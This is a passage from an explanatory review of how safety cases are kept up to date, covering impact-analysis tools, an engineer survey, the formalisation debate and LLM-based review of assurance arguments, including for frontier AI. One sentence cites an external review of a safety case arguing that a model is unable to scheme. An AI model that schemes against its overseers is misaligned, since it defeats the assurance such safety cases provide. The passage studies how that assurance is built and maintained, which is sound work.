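In 2024, Cârlan and co-authors reused this work to propose dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a semi-automated system for revising a safety case over time. The system links claims to live metrics through "Checkable Safety Arguments" and "Safety Performance Indicators", and its demonstration uses a cyber-related template.

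Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. This suggests that Cârlan's completeness check would need a list of hazards that developers extend after each discovery. Her evidence check would probably need the model version and deployment conditions behind each test result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) supports this by recommending that safety cases define triggers for reassessment and limits of validity in such terms.

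In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that many frontier AI safety cases cover only deployment or treat development briefly. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, not because test flights didn't crash. If they are right, automated checks would keep a deployment-only argument up to date, but the argument would still be incomplete.

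*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a separate framework, the Composable Assurance Framework, which ties each machine-readable claim to a dataset or model by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. When a file changes, software re-checks only the claims that depend on it. Zhao illustrates the framework with one chatbot and acknowledges that it works best for measurable evidence. For subjective questions such as value alignment, Zhao suggests signed expert reviews. A hash would show that the parking brake's test report is out of date, because versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the software are different files. It would also raise a false alarm if the supplier had only corrected a comment in the source files.

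## What the literature review and an industry survey show

Other researchers had worked on safety case maintenance for about two decades before Cârlan's checks appeared. In their 2021 literature review, Cârlan and colleagues set out to find and compare all this work. They started from an existing survey of safety case tools, went through the proceedings of ten conferences, searched six databases and followed citations. They kept only peer-reviewed English papers published from 2000 to 2020 that dealt with safety cases rather than, for example, security cases.

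The literature review covers 65 papers describing 26 approaches. The numbers given for each step of the search add up to only 50 papers, and the difference is not explained.

They judged each approach by six criteria. The first two follow Kelly and McDermid's distinction between direct and indirect effects. The counts below come from the review's main table.

| Criterion | Approaches that meet it, out of 26 |
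|---|---|
| Finds the elements that a change hits directly | 23 |
| Traces indirect effects through the argument | 8 |
| Raises no false alarms | 9 |
| Measures the impact in numbers | 2 |
| Gives guidance on updating the safety case | 16 |
| Has tool support | 24 |

Fifteen approaches find only the directly affected elements. Three others regenerate the argument instead of doing impact analysis. The review gives the number of approaches that offer no guidance as nine in its text but ten in its table.

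The authors also recorded which of ten kinds of change each approach handles. Three are general: deleting, adding or modifying any work product. The other seven are changes to requirements, the architecture, traces, risk ratings such as ASILs, verification evidence, the operating environment and system parameters.

According to the literature review, no approach handled a change to the assumptions about the operating environment. For example, if the parking brake's makers approved the car for towing, an engineer would have to reread every claim that assumed a car without a trailer. "No approach" is slightly too strong, because the review also mentions that one platform, AMASS, can update a component's contracts after such a change.

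These ratings come from reading papers, not from running the tools. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misjudged approaches with few published details.

### How engineers analyse changes

Several of the review's ten kinds of change come from a survey of working engineers. De la Vara, Borg and colleagues received 97 valid responses between November 2013 and January 2014 and reported the results in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016). The respondents had worked in 28 countries and 16 industries, most often aerospace. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, so the sample isn't random.

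One survey question was about how much help engineers get from tools when a given work product changes. The percentages leave out people who answered "I don't know".

| What changed | Analysis is fully manual | A tool at least suggests what the change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 32% | 52% |
| Requirements | 40% | 26% |
| Safety analysis results | 41% | 36% |
| Safety cases | 56% | 16% |
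| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 11% |

Assumptions and operating conditions had the least automation in practice, and Cârlan and colleagues later found the same gap in the research. De la Vara and colleagues link poor management of changes to such assumptions and conditions to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

About 29% of respondents reported that changes to other evidence had affected a safety case in only a few projects or none. This is odd because a safety case refers to so much other evidence. De la Vara and colleagues suggest that teams may write the safety case after most changes are over, that the changes may not matter to the argument, or that teams may fail to update the safety case. The survey results don't show which of these explanations apply.

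Half of the respondents to a question about difficulties said they had lacked adequate tool support in most or all of their projects. Respondents with more automation complained about their tools almost as often (correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.02), which weakens the case for automation. The researchers interpret this to mean that engineers need tools that help them decide what to do next, as well as list possible effects. The survey is now almost 13 years old, so it is weak evidence about current practice.

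### Tracing every possible effect

The best argument for tracing effects broadly, as the tool MMINT-A does, is that a missed alarm can leave a false claim in the safety case, while a false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time. Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) describe the underlying algorithm in *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*. The algorithm needs models of the system before and after the change, the safety case, and links between them.

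The program first follows dependencies within the system models to find every part that the change could affect. It then follows the links from those parts into the safety case, and continues through the argument. Each element gets one of three labels:

- "Revise" means that the element refers to something that engineers deleted or modified.
- "Recheck" means that the claim may no longer hold or the evidence may no longer apply.
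- "Reuse" means that the change does not affect the element.

Kokaly and colleagues argue that the algorithm never misses an affected element. This depends on a complete set of links, because the algorithm can't follow a dependency that nobody recorded.

The example is a car's powered sliding door, which must not open above 15 km/h. A redundant switch cuts the power to the door's motor above that speed. When the engineers remove the switch, the algorithm labels eight elements "revise" and four "recheck".

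The authors accept that the basic algorithm flags too much, and they propose six refinements:

- Link individual terms in a claim to the models, so that engineers revise only the terms that changed.
- Record which kinds of change matter to each claim.
- Take account of the strategy's logic. If any one of several sub-claims is enough, doubt about one need not spread upwards.
- Don't recheck a claim after a change that only renames something.
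- Don't recheck a claim because its evidence has become stronger.
- Separate changes to an ASIL from changes to the claim itself.

To illustrate the second refinement, suppose the door model allows two states, "open" and "closed", and engineers add a third, "stuck". They then need to revise a claim about what happens when the door is "not closed", because that now includes "stuck", but they can keep a claim about what happens when the door is open.

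To estimate the effort saved, the authors assume that revising takes two units of effort and rechecking takes one. On that assumption, linking individual terms reduces the effort for the sliding-door change from 48 units to 28. The algorithm still flags the same 12 elements, but the effort falls because there are fewer terms to revise within them. The authors do not estimate the savings from the other five refinements, and they left a trial on a large industrial example for later.

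### Regenerating the argument

If a program can rebuild the argument from current data, nobody has to work out which parts a change has damaged. AdvoCATE, a tool by Denney and Pai, does this with argument patterns. The engineer fills in a table that matches each blank in the pattern to the name of a hazard, requirement or design element, and the program generates the argument. With a suitable pattern, adding the fire hazard H3 to the parking brake's table would produce a new branch for H3, but someone would still have to find evidence for it.

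AdvoCATE's table contains names, not live links, so the engineer must notice a change and decide when to regenerate the argument. In 2015, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a version that links the patterns directly to the design models and fills them in again after a change. According to Cârlan and colleagues, it does so even when the change does not affect the argument. They also found that neither approach includes guidance on what engineers should do when a claim or its evidence turns out to be invalid.

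In the 2020 paper on checkable safety cases, Cârlan and colleagues present their checks partly as an addition to tools such as AdvoCATE, because a failed check could show users when to regenerate. They also argue that repairing only the damaged part lets engineers keep verification results and arguments that are still valid.

### Updating while the system runs

Some systems change their own configuration during operation, faster than any engineer could revise a document. Data from operation can also contradict the predictions in the original argument. For these situations, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015 (a different proposal from the 2024 one for frontier AI). Monitors on the running system supply data for updating the safety case. ENTRUST, a related method for software that reconfigures itself, repeats verification after each reconfiguration and then regenerates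 the argument.

Only two approaches in the review quantify the impact of a change. Dynamic safety cases estimate how it affects confidence in the argument, while SANESAM recalculates failure probabilities, but for hardware alone. Cârlan and colleagues found no details of how to implement the confidence estimate, no tool and no worked example. They also point out that the runtime methods respond only to changes in system parameters. A newly discovered hazard such as H3 would not trigger them.

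### Cârlan's case against broad tracing

Cârlan and colleagues consider MMINT-A too conservative, because it flags every part of the safety case linked to a model element whenever that element changes in any way. Their own checks respond only to particular changes that affect particular types of claim, so they should flag less, and each warning also includes a suggested repair.

They also concede that MMINT-A can cover changes for which they have not defined a check. Their checks cover only a few kinds of change and would not detect a reworded hazard.

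Their criticism applies to the basic algorithm. In the paper they cite for it, Kokaly and colleagues propose the six refinements. One of these, recording which changes matter to each claim, is close to Cârlan's own idea. In the 2021 review, Cârlan and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information to safety cases.

Both methods become more precise by relying on experts to say in advance which changes matter. If an expert leaves a relevant change off the list, neither tool will flag it. The basic MMINT-A algorithm avoids that risk by flagging everything, which makes it a sensible fallback. However, in 2017 it could not detect when a new component required a new claim, which Cârlan's completeness check is designed to do.

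### Is Cârlan's method free of false alarms?

The review rates Checkable Safety Cases as free of false alarms. Cârlan and Gallina worked on both the method and the review, so they were rating their own work. They weren't always lenient, since they rated Cârlan's earlier tool, ExplicitCase, as prone to false alarms. But there are good reasons to doubt the rating of Checkable Safety Cases.

The review's table and text differ on which changes the method handles. The table lists deletions, additions, and changes to the architecture, traces and risk ratings. The text lists deletions, additions, modifications of any work product, and changes to requirements and the architecture.

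The more serious problem is the refinement check, which marks a verification result as outdated after any change to the verified component or requirement. The review criticises other tools based on formal verification for doing the same, on the grounds that not every change invalidates the evidence. The table and the text both list architecture changes, so the rating doesn't meet the review's own standard, whichever list is right.

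A program can repeat the verification, so this kind of false alarm may take computing time but little human effort. The rating is reasonable for deleted requirements and missing goals. It would be fair to say that the method raises few false alarms for certain changes, but not that it raises none.

At least one other entry in the same column of the table is questionable. It lists Hawkins and colleagues' approach as free of false alarms, but the text criticizes that approach for reacting to harmless changes.

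The review has no criterion for missed alarms. A tool that checked for only one rare change could still get a perfect rating for accuracy. This favours narrow methods such as Cârlan's over broad ones such as MMINT-A, whose main advantage is that it should miss less.

Nobody in this dispute has measured either kind of error. Cârlan and colleagues judged the approaches from publications, Kokaly and colleagues calculated costs from assumed values, and de la Vara and colleagues asked engineers about their experience. To settle the matter, researchers could take a real safety case with a record of past changes, ask engineers which elements each change invalidated, and compare their answers with each tool's warnings.

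### Is formalisation worth the effort?

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon raises the more basic objection that formal safety arguments may solve a problem that hardly exists. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that propose formalising all or part of such arguments, including the one containing Denney and Pai's definition, on which Cârlan's checks are based. None provides substantial evidence of a benefit, or even evidence that the errors a formal check can catch are common. Formalisation also has a drawback, because managers, operators and assessors need to read a safety case, and many of them can't read formal logic.

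A program can check the form of an argument but not what its words mean. In Graydon's example, a program receives the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and deduces that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The deduction is valid in form, but the premises use "bank" in two different senses.

Graydon also reviews an earlier study by Greenwell and colleagues, who examined three real safety arguments. They found 45 reasoning errors, including 16 cases of using the wrong reasons and 10 of ambiguous language. None of the seven kinds of error is strictly an error of form.

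The usual reply is to formalise only the parts of an argument that suit formalisation. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed this in 2010, hoping to save expert reviewers' time for the rest. Cârlan's checkable fragments follow the same principle. Graydon answers that people can't safely review only the informal parts. For example, a formal premise about a program's running time may come from measurements taken on the assumption that nothing interrupts it, and a reviewer can't tell whether this matters without seeing how the argument uses the figure.

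Part of the objection doesn't apply to Cârlan's method. Typed elements still appear in an ordinary GSN diagram, so most readers don't need formal logic, except for the contracts in FASTEN.Safe. Her checks mainly detect disagreement between the argument and the models, not invalid deductions. But the demand for evidence applies in full, because nobody has shown how often real safety cases lack a claim about a new hazard or refer to a deleted requirement, or how often an ordinary review would miss these errors.

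Rushby agreed that experiments were needed to confirm the benefit. Graydon suggests an experiment that would suit Cârlan's tools, in which some volunteers fill in argument patterns by hand, others use a tool that checks their work, and researchers compare the errors.

### Automated review since 2025

Large language models can process the free text that Cârlan's checks cannot, so several groups have tried them on safety arguments. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveys 14 works on the subject. Eight of them tested how well the idea works, but Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of the eight showed that it works.

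In one test, researchers asked a model for objections to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The model's objections fully matched more than half of those that people had written. But Graydon and Lehman point out that in tests of this kind, the model may have seen the published examples during training, and that the examples are much smaller than real safety cases. Current models are far more capable than those in the survey, so the old scores are a poor guide to their abilities, but a test with these flaws would be just as unreliable today.

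Graydon and Lehman also question comparing models with unaided people. If a model is useful because it has learned common objections, a printed checklist of them might help a human reviewer as much.

In *LLMs as Judges*, published later that year, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) proposed combining language models with formal rules. They express established review criteria as logical rules and write prompts from them, so that the model judges a GSN safety case against explicit criteria. This could complement Cârlan's checks, because a model might detect that a reworded hazard no longer matches a claim.

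Changes in the operating context remain difficult to handle. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) write in *Defeater Cards* that frameworks for continuous assurance still need triggers specified in advance and do not support contextual changes. The paper proposes a standard form for recording each "defeater", meaning anything that could undermine a claim. The form includes the conditions in which the defeater applies and the events that should prompt engineers to reconsider it. For the parking brake, an engineer could list towing as such an event, but would have to think of it first.
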